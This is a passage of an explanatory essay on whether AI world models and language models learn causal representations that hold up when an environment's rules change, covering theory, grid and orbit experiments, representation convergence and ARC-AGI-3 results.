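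The theorem's assumptions also limit what it implies about changed rules. The agent must be robust to interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which probably no real system is. An agent that copes with fewer changes needs only part of the causal model. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its score by changing the environment, such as the four-button game, where every press moves the piece. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

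It matters more that the agent is told what has changed. This strengthens the main result, because an agent needs to know at least as much when it isn't told about the change. But it weakens the converse, which Richens and Everitt also proved, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a change, because the agent has to know what the change was. In the game with a memory, most of the problem is finding out that a button's effect now depends on the previous press.

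### When the easiest thing to predict is the wrong thing

Even if the data contain everything a model needs, the training objective may reward it for learning something else. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that prediction has this fault systematically and that scaling makes it worse. The basic construction has two changing quantities, a system s that someone cares about and an environment e that acts on it:

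s′ = a·s + c·e + noise

e′ = b·e + noise

An encoder compresses s and e into one number, y, which is their weighted sum, and a predictor forecasts the next y from the current one. Liu proves that for some values of a, b, c and the noise, the encoder that tracks s alone does not have the lowest error. In those cases, extra capacity never makes the s-only encoder the best, because a more powerful family that includes all the weighted sums still contains an encoder with lower error. In 2,695 training runs with small networks, an average of 49% of the encoder's sensitivity was to the system and the rest was to the environment.

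The proof is less damaging than it sounds, mainly because the encoder has to fit two quantities into one number. An encoder with room for two numbers could keep both. The objective is also unusual because it measures the error in predicting y, which the encoder itself outputs, so an encoder can do well by producing a y that hardly varies. In Liu's worked example, the best encoder does this by mixing s and e in nearly equal parts, which almost cancel. The variance of y and the prediction error are then both about 0.074, so the forecast explains almost none of the variation. The weight on s is also slightly larger than the weight on e, contrary to the theorem's wording.

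Tracking e is also probably not a causal mistake, since e does act on s. Liu's own supplementary calculation shows that the best one-number encoder for predicting only the next s consists almost entirely of e, with an error of 0.050 against 0.174 for the encoder that tracks s.

A second experiment used a more realistic system, an oscillator pushed by a randomly drifting environment. Liu gave 100 small recurrent networks both the oscillator and the environment as input, and trained 51 of them to predict both and 49 to predict only the oscillator. By Liu's measure, the environment dominated the internal representation in 55% of the first group and 24% of the second. The measure counts a network as dominated if its best-matching unit correlates even slightly more with the environment than with the oscillator, and nearly all the networks were close to that threshold. When Liu required a margin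 of 5%, only one network in the first group and none in the second still counted. Liu calls this part of the evidence weak and relies more on a test in which the environment's random kicks doubled in size and it returned to its average three times as fast. The median error of the networks that predicted both rose to 1.82 times its earlier value, while the median error of those that predicted only the oscillator did not change (a ratio of 1.00).

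That difference may have nothing to do with representations. The networks in the first group also had to predict the environment, which had become noisier. In Liu's settings, the variance of the unpredictable part of each step is proportional to 0.09 for the oscillator and 0.04 for the environment, and doubling the kicks raises the second figure to 0.16. If the error covers everything a network predicts, even a perfect forecaster given the new rules would have an error that rises by a factor of (0.09 + 0.16) / (0.09 + 0.04) = 1.92. If it predicted only the oscillator, its error would not rise. The measured ratios are close to these values, so the test gives little reason to think that one group had learned a more fragile representation.

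A prediction loss counts errors in everything it covers, whether or not anyone cares about them, so a model with limited capacity will learn whatever reduces the total loss most. Larger models have more capacity, so scaling should help with this problem.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Liu's. They argue that a shortcut, meaning a correlation that holds in some environments and reverses in others, makes a predictor use extra bits each time it fails. Suppose that learning the true mechanism takes 1,000 more bits than learning the shortcut, and that the shortcut adds 20 bits in each environment where it fails. Beyond 50 such environments, the mechanism takes fewer bits in total. Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold in regression, where a general method replaced memorising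 once there were enough different tasks. Dittrich and Kinne's argument requires that the training environments differ in ways that resemble interventions, and that the world consist of mechanisms that can change separately. Their paper is a theoretical synthesis with proposed tests, so it does not establish that ordinary training data meet these conditions. But it does identify why Liu's construction cannot represent predictive training in general, since each network in Liu's experiments trains under a single set of rules and nothing penalises a shortcut.

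### Distinctions that training never needed

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks which differences between possible worlds a language model has to keep track of. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far and Y the next token (a word or part of one). An encoding turns W into a code X and may give several states the same code. The lowest loss that the encoding allows is

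H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the exact state of the world. The second is the amount that merging states adds. It is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that predict the same next token in every training context. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical, meaning it is faithful to the world as far as the training tasks require.

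Suppose a model has to predict two equally common games that are identical except that in one of them, "up" straight after "left" usually moves the piece down. If no training record contains that sequence, treating the two games as one doesn't make the model's training predictions any worse. Now suppose the sequence occurs in one of every thousand contexts, and the piece then moves up with probability 0.9 in one game and 0.1 in the other. Merging the games increases the prediction loss by 0.53 bits in those contexts, but by only about 0.0005 bits on average across all contexts. Dalla Riva also proves that if training includes some pressure towards simple encodings, the model should drop any distinction whose average benefit is too small. A rule that hardly ever affected predictions in training could easily matter a great deal after release.

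A model won't necessarily lose every distinction that was unnecessary in training, because an encoding can keep extra distinctions without increasing prediction error. Only the simplest of the best encodings discards them all. Dalla Riva assumes a pressure towards simplicity but doesn't show that standard training creates it.

Dalla Riva also proves that information in the input does not enlarge the set of world states that a frozen model can tell apart. This follows directly from the definition of the set, which already counts two states as distinguishable if the model would respond to them differently in at least one possible context. The result therefore does not rule out in-context adaptation as a remedy, though it may seem to. A model that works out a new button assignment from three presses is consistent with the proof, because the definition already counted those assignments as distinguishable.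 The result does imply that if two worlds lead to the same output after every possible input, no prompt will enable the model to tell them apart.

Even a model that can tell two worlds apart may act badly in them. Dalla Riva separates the loss caused by the encoding from the loss caused by using it badly, and suggests that written-out reasoning may reduce the second kind. The models that Lepori and colleagues tested seem to have had this second problem, since they often encoded new meanings from their input but then struggled to use them.

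The theorem covers only a fixed encoding. If a developer changes the weights for each task, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of task data), different tasks can have different encodings and the proof no longer applies. This removes an obstacle but does not show that such changes will work. Adding tasks to the training mix also helps, because it can split states that the model had merged and never forces the model to merge states it previously had to separate. Dalla Riva concludes that parameter count alone cannot guarantee an adequate encoding, because a larger model can make more distinctions but the data determine which ones it needs.

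A small experiment shows how strongly training data can affect what a model learns. Dalla Riva trained tiny language models on code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and compared how well they predicted correct code and code with shuffled brackets. Models trained on code with all the brackets removed showed no preference (a difference of −0.002 in the loss). When a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, the difference rose to 0.46, and when all of it did, to 0.78. The models learned the distinction through ordinary prediction as soon as it affected the next token, without being told which code was balanced.

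### Environments that react

So far the environment has taken no notice of the model. Markets, opponents and users do take notice, and their reactions can change the rules. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this case against the large statistical models that economists were using to compare government policies. Such a model has the form

y′ = F(y, x, θ, ε)

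where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, ε is chance and θ stands for parameters fitted to past data. To compare two policies, economists changed x and kept θ. But θ summarises how people decide what to buy, what to invest and what prices to set. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something different, so θ changes as well. Lucas had a particular claim in mind, that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation.

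One of his examples, simplified here, concerns spending. Suppose people spend 90% of any change in income that they expect to last and save all temporary gains. They can't tell the two kinds of change apart, so they go by experience. If lasting changes have made up 80% of the variation in their income, they treat 80 cents of each extra dollar as lasting and spend 72 cents. A statistical model fitted to this period will predict spending well. The government then relies on the model's estimate and tries to stimulate the economy with frequent one-off payments. Once people notice that only a quarter of the variation is now lasting, they spend about 22 cents of each extra dollar, so the policy has made the estimate of 72 cents wrong.

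Lucas accepted that the forecasters were successful and expected them to improve. Much of their success came from repeatedly refitting the models, which works in the short term because people usually adapt slowly. Refitting lets a model adjust to a change that has begun, but a government can't use it to learn what a policy will do before anyone has tried it. The same distinction applies to an AI system that updates its weights after release.

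Lucas's own approach relies on some part of people's behavior staying the same when policy changes, and this weakens his critique. In the spending example, people always spend 90% of what they expect to last, so a model that had learned how people form expectations could have predicted the fall to 22 cents. Predictive training might teach this if the data covered enough different policies and people's reactions to them, just as training on many button assignments teaches a model to expect new ones. Economic history may not contain enough different policies, but a shortage of data does not make the task impossible.

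A model's own influence is harder to learn from its training data. Suppose a company publishes a forecast of tonight's electricity price, and battery owners buy more when they expect a low price. Suppose also that the actual price, in euros per megawatt-hour, is 60 minus half the forecast. If the company forecasts €20, the price will be €50, and if it forecasts €40, the price will be €40. So €40 is an accurate forecast, but the company can find it only if it knows how buyers react to its forecasts. It cannot learn this from records made before anyone published forecasts. It might get a good estimate from records of how buyers reacted to other forecasters, or by publishing its own forecasts for a few weeks and watching the results.

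### What the arguments exclude together

Richens and Everitt show that an agent that does well under every local intervention must have the causal model. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that passive records do not determine that model without further assumptions. Therefore, no method that trains only on passive records can guarantee such robustness, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. A network could still be robust by luck, for example if it has a built-in preference for simple mechanisms and the true mechanism happens to be simple.

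This impossibility does not apply to systems trained on varied records of actions and their results, or to systems that can act and observe the outcome before they commit themselves. A frozen model of this kind can still fail because, as noted earlier, it may assign no probability to the new rules. It may also be too small to represent everything that could matter, which is the starting point of the big world hypothesis, an argument for continual learning. But none of the theorems shows how often real changes will make a broadly trained model fail.

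Most of these cases would also be hard for systems whose weights are not frozen. Neither a person nor a system that updated its weights after every picture could work out the answer from the still pictures, because the pictures don't contain it. A frozen model that could switch the lamp on ten times and remember the results would probably get it right.

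## Does more pretraining produce representations that survive a change of rules?

Developers can forecast fairly precisely how much a model's prediction error will fall if they spend more on pretraining. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Physical AI* (2026). For computation, the law has the form

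L = A · (C / C₀)^−b

where L is the loss, C is the computation, C₀ is a reference amount, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to actual training runs. With b = 0.07, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 0.85, and the next factor of ten multiplies it by 0.85 again. The forecasts can reach well beyond the runs they are based on. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data, then predicted the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much computation, all to within 1%.

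But L is an average over data like the training data. As earlier examples showed, a rule that rarely matters in training hardly affects L, and L can fall while the model gets worse at new tasks. To find out whether more pretraining helps when the rules change, someone has to pretrain models by different amounts and then test them under changed rules.

Image models provided some early evidence, though only about changed inputs rather than changed rules. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs. It scored about 76% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, and so did a conventional model trained on ImageNet itself. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the conventional model dropped to 25% and CLIP only to 60%. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested several possible causes of this robustness and concluded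 that the main one was the variety of CLIP's training pictures, while the amount of data and the use of language contributed little. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed sketches, paintings and similar pictures from a very large training set, and CLIP models trained on the rest did much worse on such pictures. So a good part of CLIP's robustness to these styles came from having trained on them.

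### Hidden rules on two small grids

Yan and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for changed rules. They trained visual world models at 14 budgets in one environment and 12 in another, froze the weights, and gave the models up to 256 records from games with unseen rules.

In the first environment, MechanismGrid, a piece moves around a 17-by-17 board with obstacles. The models trained on games that each used one of nine rules: normal controls, the three rotations, a left-right mirror, a bounce off walls, a south wind that displaces the piece, a wind that blows in opposite directions on the two halves of the board, and a gate that blocks sideways movement in every second row. Each test game combined two of these rules.

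In the second environment, KeyDoor, the piece needs a key to get through a door. The four test games used combinations of rules that did not appear in training. One combined a half turn with a left-right mirror, which is equivalent to swapping up and down. The ideal predictor trained only on rotations had failed on that same swap.

The records came from random presses in the test game. The model predicted the encoding of the next picture. Yan and colleagues compared its prediction with the encodings of all the possible next states, and counted it as correct if the nearest one belonged to the true next state.

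At the smallest MechanismGrid budget, the model was right 30.5% of the time with or without the records. At the largest, with about 5,000 times as much computation, it was right 69.1% of the time with 256 records and 34.6% without, so the gain from context had grown by 34.5 percentage points. In KeyDoor, the gain grew by 75.7 points over an 800-fold increase in computation. Since accuracy without records rose by only four points in MechanismGrid, the extra pretraining there mainly improved the model's use of the records. This is good evidence that scaling alone can improve adaptation.

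The evidence is limited, though. Accuracy on MechanismGrid levelled off near 70%, the largest model had only 790,000 weights, and each budget had one main training run. Yan and colleagues repeated some budgets with three runs each. In these repeats, the gain usually grew with computation, but it fell in two of the three runs at the highest MechanismGrid budget they repeated.

They also altered the context to find out what the models were using. The table gives results for unseen pairs of rules in MechanismGrid, averaged over three models.

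| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same board | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different board | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same board | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, each action moved to the next record | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One record, repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Records from a different board helped as much as records from the same one, so the models were using what the actions did, not what the board looked like. Models given records from the wrong rules did worse than models given none. A model that still had its old records after the rules changed would have much the same problem.

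Reversing the order of the records made no difference, because the model receives no information about their order. Its input also doesn't include the player's last press, so it can't represent a button whose effect depends on that press, however much pretraining it gets.

In separate studies at a fixed scale, Yan and colleagues trained on a longer list of 43 rules with one left out. When they left out the quarter turn, training included the 23 other ways of assigning four directions to four buttons. Accuracy on the quarter turn rose from 33.9% without records to 98.9% with 256 records. None of the training rules fitted the new game, so the network must have learned something more general than those rules.

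The result was worse for a gate rule that was missing from training. Training included gates in odd rows and in columns, while the test game had gates in even rows, which block sideways movement. With records, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but accuracy on the questions where the gate should have stopped the piece fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. The model had adapted to nearly everything about the game except its one unusual rule, a failure that isn't visible in the overall accuracy.

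Predicting outside the trained range of a parameter was also harder. Models trained on a mass pushed by forces multiplied by −3, −2, 2 and 3 had to predict its motion at multipliers of −4 and 4. With 256 records, they picked the right picture out of 64 candidates 32.9% of the time, up from 11.7% with no records. This is far better than chance but too inaccurate for most uses.

These tests covered new combinations and parameter values, not new kinds of rule. The worlds were also small, and their rules stayed fixed throughout each game.

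### Lower loss and fewer goals reached

A world model is useful for acting only if a planner can choose good actions with it. In the grid experiments, the planner proposed 128 sequences of four actions and used the world model to predict where each would lead. A second network estimated how far each predicted state was from the goal. The planner concentrated on the best sequences and repeated this a few times, then carried out the first action and planned again.

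In MechanismGrid, the benefit of context for reaching goals rose to 45.9 percentage points as computation increased, then fell to 26.6 points at the largest budget. Yan and colleagues also tried a planner that had the true distances to the goal and a library of images for decoding the predictions. Its success declined too, so the problem was probably the world model's predictions. In KeyDoor, the planner with this extra information reached nearly every goal at the larger budgets, so the predictions were good enough, but the ordinary planner did not make full use of them. Its benefit from context grew by only 23.4 points, even though the accuracy gain grew by 75.7.

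The prediction errors in MechanismGrid support the same conclusion. Yan and colleagues compared the last quarter of training with the quarter before it in six runs. Error on the training rules fell in all six, by between 7% and 29%, but error on unseen pairs of rules rose in five, by up to 22%. They call this compositional overfitting, meaning that the model fits the separate rules more closely while its predictions for their combinations get worse. This resembles what happened in the regression experiments below the threshold of task diversity, and nine rules may also be too few.

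KeyDoor showed no such decline, and its training did include combinations. The more varied training may have prevented the decline, but so may the labels the models also learned from, which gave the positions of the piece and the key. The KeyDoor models' largest training budget was also 31 times smaller than MechanismGrid's, so they may have stopped training too soon for the decline to appear.

Better prediction sometimes does come with better control. *Physical AI* describes a study by Baniodeh and colleagues of models trained on 500,000 hours of driving. Loss followed a power law, and performance also improved in tests where the models' choices affected what happened next. The paper also describes a study by Ai and colleagues in which simulated robots had to walk with bodies that were not in the training set. Adding new bodies to that set helped more than adding data from bodies already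 in it.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can predict well because it has learned a rule or a regularity that the rule produces. Gravity makes each planet follow an ellipse, so a forecaster could compute the force at every moment or continue the ellipse. Both methods give good forecasts until the rule changes. If gravity started to weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square, the ellipses would disappear. A forecaster who had learned only ellipses would have to start again, while one who computed the force would need to correct one exponent.

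Some data fit two different rules equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a single circular orbit, on which a pull that grows in proportion to distance and a pull that falls with the square of distance produce identical motion. At twice the radius, the first pull is eight times as strong as the second, so data from a range of orbits would distinguish them.

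Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found no sign of Newton's law even in a transformer trained on orbits of many sizes and shapes. The model had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

Their test for a world model measures how the network generalises from a little new data. They made 100 small datasets, each of which assigned numbers to orbits using a simple formula based on the true Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and velocities). They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset. If the network represented orbits by their Newtonian states, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits with similar states. Often they did not, and they also gave similar answers for orbits with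 very different states.

Next they trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The correct formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not involve distance at all. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When the same program worked from the answers of a simple method that had the true state as its input, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

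That comparison is a little unfair, because only the simple method was given the planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, but the network couldn't work it out from the planet's positions, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two force readings from each test orbit, which in principle supply the missing information. They then repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals both masses, and got another wrong formula. So missing information is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

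Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn just enough about the board to predict legal moves. A model trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. We would expect something like this from Dalla Riva's theorem about merged states.

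Even so, the pretrained Othello models were a much better starting point than untrained ones. When the task was to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer's accuracy was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without. A representation can evidently help with new tasks even if it doesn't match the true state of the game.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro five orbits, with ten force values for each orbit and no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining points were poor. The test was small and used models from 2025. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data, so this was more a test of whether they could recognise where to apply the law than of whether they had learned it.

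In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the published orbit model and attributed its failure, at least in part, to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had only partly learned which bins were next to each other, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute a force.

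In experiments with a simpler motion, Liu and colleagues found that using fewer bins improved the map far more than enlarging the codes did. They then trained networks on plain coordinates, adding noise to make them robust to their own errors. Networks given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), while those given only two encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

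The networks given more of the past also predicted better, so training only to minimise prediction error would have favoured the ellipse. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent the force by restricting it to the last two states, on the assumption that the next state depends only on those.

They speculate that a model that computes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Restricting the input to two positions made the network learn the rule, but it would also prevent the network from adapting to a new rule without retraining. All the training orbits had the same strength of gravity, and two positions contain no evidence that it has changed. A network that sees 100 positions at least has that evidence in its input.

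The prediction task can matter as much as the input data. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained networks on a task that resembles walking along a corridor. Given an arbitrary code for the current position and a number of steps, the network had to predict the new position. When the training moves were all short, networks could do this perfectly with unordered internal encodings. When the longest moves spanned about half the corridor, the encodings formed a line that matched the corridor. Longer moves require the network to learn many more combinations of position and step, which makes memorising them harder and favours the simpler layout.

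Larger models seem to learn more physics overall, though not evenly. *Principia* (2026) compares small and large versions of two video generators, Cosmos and Wan. The larger Cosmos, seven times the size of the smaller one, scored 0.29 higher on friction and 0.24 higher on pendulums, but 0.09 lower on how high things bounce. The larger Wan improved on friction, inertia and pendulums and got slightly worse on momentum. *Principia* concludes that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem with current architectures. That conclusion seems too strong, since it rests on two pairs of models in which the improvements were much larger than the losses.

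### Shared representations or fractured ones

One argument for expecting scaling to produce good representations is that pictures and sentences are different views of the same world, so models that get good enough at predicting either might end up representing the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that this is happening. Its main evidence is that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when the language models have trained only on text.

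The usual measure uses about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own according to a language model, then count how many of those captions belong to those pictures. If three match on average, the score is 0.3.

Later tests have weakened the hypothesis without refuting it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the width and depth of the networks can inflate scores for how well their representations align. After correcting for this, it found little sign that the overall layouts of the representations converge, although close neighbours remained similar across models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that alignment with vision models has levelled off among recent language models.

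In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the captions. For 21 language models, they correlated scores on a broad knowledge exam with alignment to a vision model. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, but 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.26 with another set of short captions. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only lowered the correlation to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies usually don't correct for this kind of noise.

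The alignment is still partial. With good captions, Herbst and colleagues measured alignment scores a little above 0.3 between a vision model and a language model, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. Alignment also had no significant correlation with skill at mathematical word problems. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues found that no linear mapping could translate between existing vision and language representations (*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, 2026). They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale.

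Even full convergence would not show that representations survive a change of rules, because all of these tests use still pictures and their descriptions. Two models could represent exactly the same similarities among pictures of a lamp and a gate without either model representing which one controls the other. Convergence would be more relevant if researchers measured whether models represent the effects of actions in the same way.

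Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance can hide a bad representation. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every point's colour from its coordinates. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture but random weights and trained it in the conventional way to draw that skull, which it did almost perfectly.

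The two networks were very different inside. In the bred network, most units responded symmetrically to the left and right sides of the picture, and changing a single weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides depended on separate patchworks of units, and changing a weight just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others. They suggest that the order of learning caused the difference, since the bred skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

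If large models are like this inside, they could have trouble adapting to a change of rules. For example, a model retrained to do arithmetic differently in one context might still use the old method in others.

The evidence from large models is much thinner than that from the skull. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three tries, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that a larger model may have filled the gaps in its performance while its internal representations remain fractured. That is possible, but it means better performance can never count against the hypothesis, so testing it would require examining the model's internal representations.

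The skull is also an extreme case, because a network that has to reproduce only one picture gains nothing from representing symmetry once instead of twice. Kumar and colleagues ask, but don't answer, what would happen if it trained on two skulls, or eight, or trillions. The experiments on task diversity suggest that with enough skulls, the network might learn a general solution. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides more direct evidence from small transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent processes. Representing every joint combination would have needed 242 dimensions, while representing the processes separately would have needed only 10. The networks tended to keep the processes separate under ordinary next-token training.

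Developers may also be able to encourage better representations directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first network for making that activity easy to compress. When the first network learned to draw a butterfly, its units became visibly more regular.

They then tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from zero after 96. With standard training, the transformer mastered its practice problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not practised. With the second network, it typically needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the second network. The transformer and the training problems were the same in both cases, so the improvement did not come from scaling.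 But all the unseen problems followed the same arithmetic as the practice ones, and Sheppard and colleagues have not yet reported whether the more regular network would also relearn faster if the modulus changed.

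## Can today's models work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

The grid experiments used tiny networks trained only on grids. ARC-AGI-3 gives large commercial models a similar problem, a game whose rules they can discover only by playing it. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%, and in November one scored 100%. The models' weights did not change during play, so they had to work out each game's rules in context.

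### 135 games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's in-house studio built the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The board changes only in response to the player's actions. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

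The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They built the games from ideas they expect any player to have, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity, and characters that pursue goals. Each game has several mechanics and at least six levels, and the later levels require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. The studio also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Random play had to fail on every level after the first, even with a million moves.

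One public game, cd82, has a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the solution is to turn the container the right way and then dip it to recreate the pattern. A new player first has to press the keys to learn that one turns the container and another applies paint. A few more attempts show that the way the container faces determines which side gets the paint. The player then has to guess that the pattern in the corner is the target, and work back from it to a sequence of turns and dips.

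### What the scores measure

The basic score for a level is

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number among testers who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, where completing the level is worth only 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for losses on other levels of the same game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves is free. Later levels also count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on.

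These rules make weak players look extremely weak. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, and took three times as many actions as the baseline, would score 0.5%, the same as the best model in March. The rise from 0.5% to 100% therefore exaggerates how suddenly the models improved, although the 100% score doesn't exaggerate how well they now play.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread. It means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level, since the foundation considered only games that met this standard. The average tester scored only about 48% on the public games, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

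### Eight months of results

The first models after the March release made little progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reported a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, but it had also changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next.

Scores rose quickly from July onwards. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores for the newest models from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The last column shows higher scores that models reached with their providers' own settings for managing memory. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon apparently reached their scores in that column this way too.

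| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

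Many smaller models and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) still score near the bottom. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small 2.6%, Muse Spark Open 0.4% and Mercury 3 Preview 0.2%. Some of them do well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the coloured-grid puzzles, where DeepSeek's model scored 78.1% and Inkling 2 Small 81.7%. In those puzzles the solver receives all the evidence at the start, whereas in the games it has to produce the evidence by acting and keep track of it over many moves.

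### Wrong theories

ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out why the earlier models failed. Its staff wrote out the correct strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out the rule behind it. By its fourth step in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the container, and by its sixth, the key that applies paint. But it never connected either key to the pattern in the corner, and it scored 0%. In another game, it discovered that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but then pursued the wrong kind of overlap and a progress bar that did not exist.

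Both models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding a board with colour. It played ls20 as if it were Breakout and wasted its moves on actions that would have made sense in that game. Anticipation failed here because the model applied structure from its training to a game that only looked similar.

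Models sometimes won a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported the active character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, so the model needed a structurally different account of the rules. Instead, it kept its earlier account and went on clicking targets to fill them.

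The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including some correct ones, but rarely committed to any of them. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A frozen model evidently has to discard wrong hypotheses and plan with what remains, as well as come up with the right one.

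### Astra's notes

GPT-6 Astra did this far better. The most striking evidence in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the notes the model chose to carry forward, in which it invented a compact shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, it wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a colour. Other notes listed which screen coordinates operated which control, or recorded the turn number and the player's position, direction and load.

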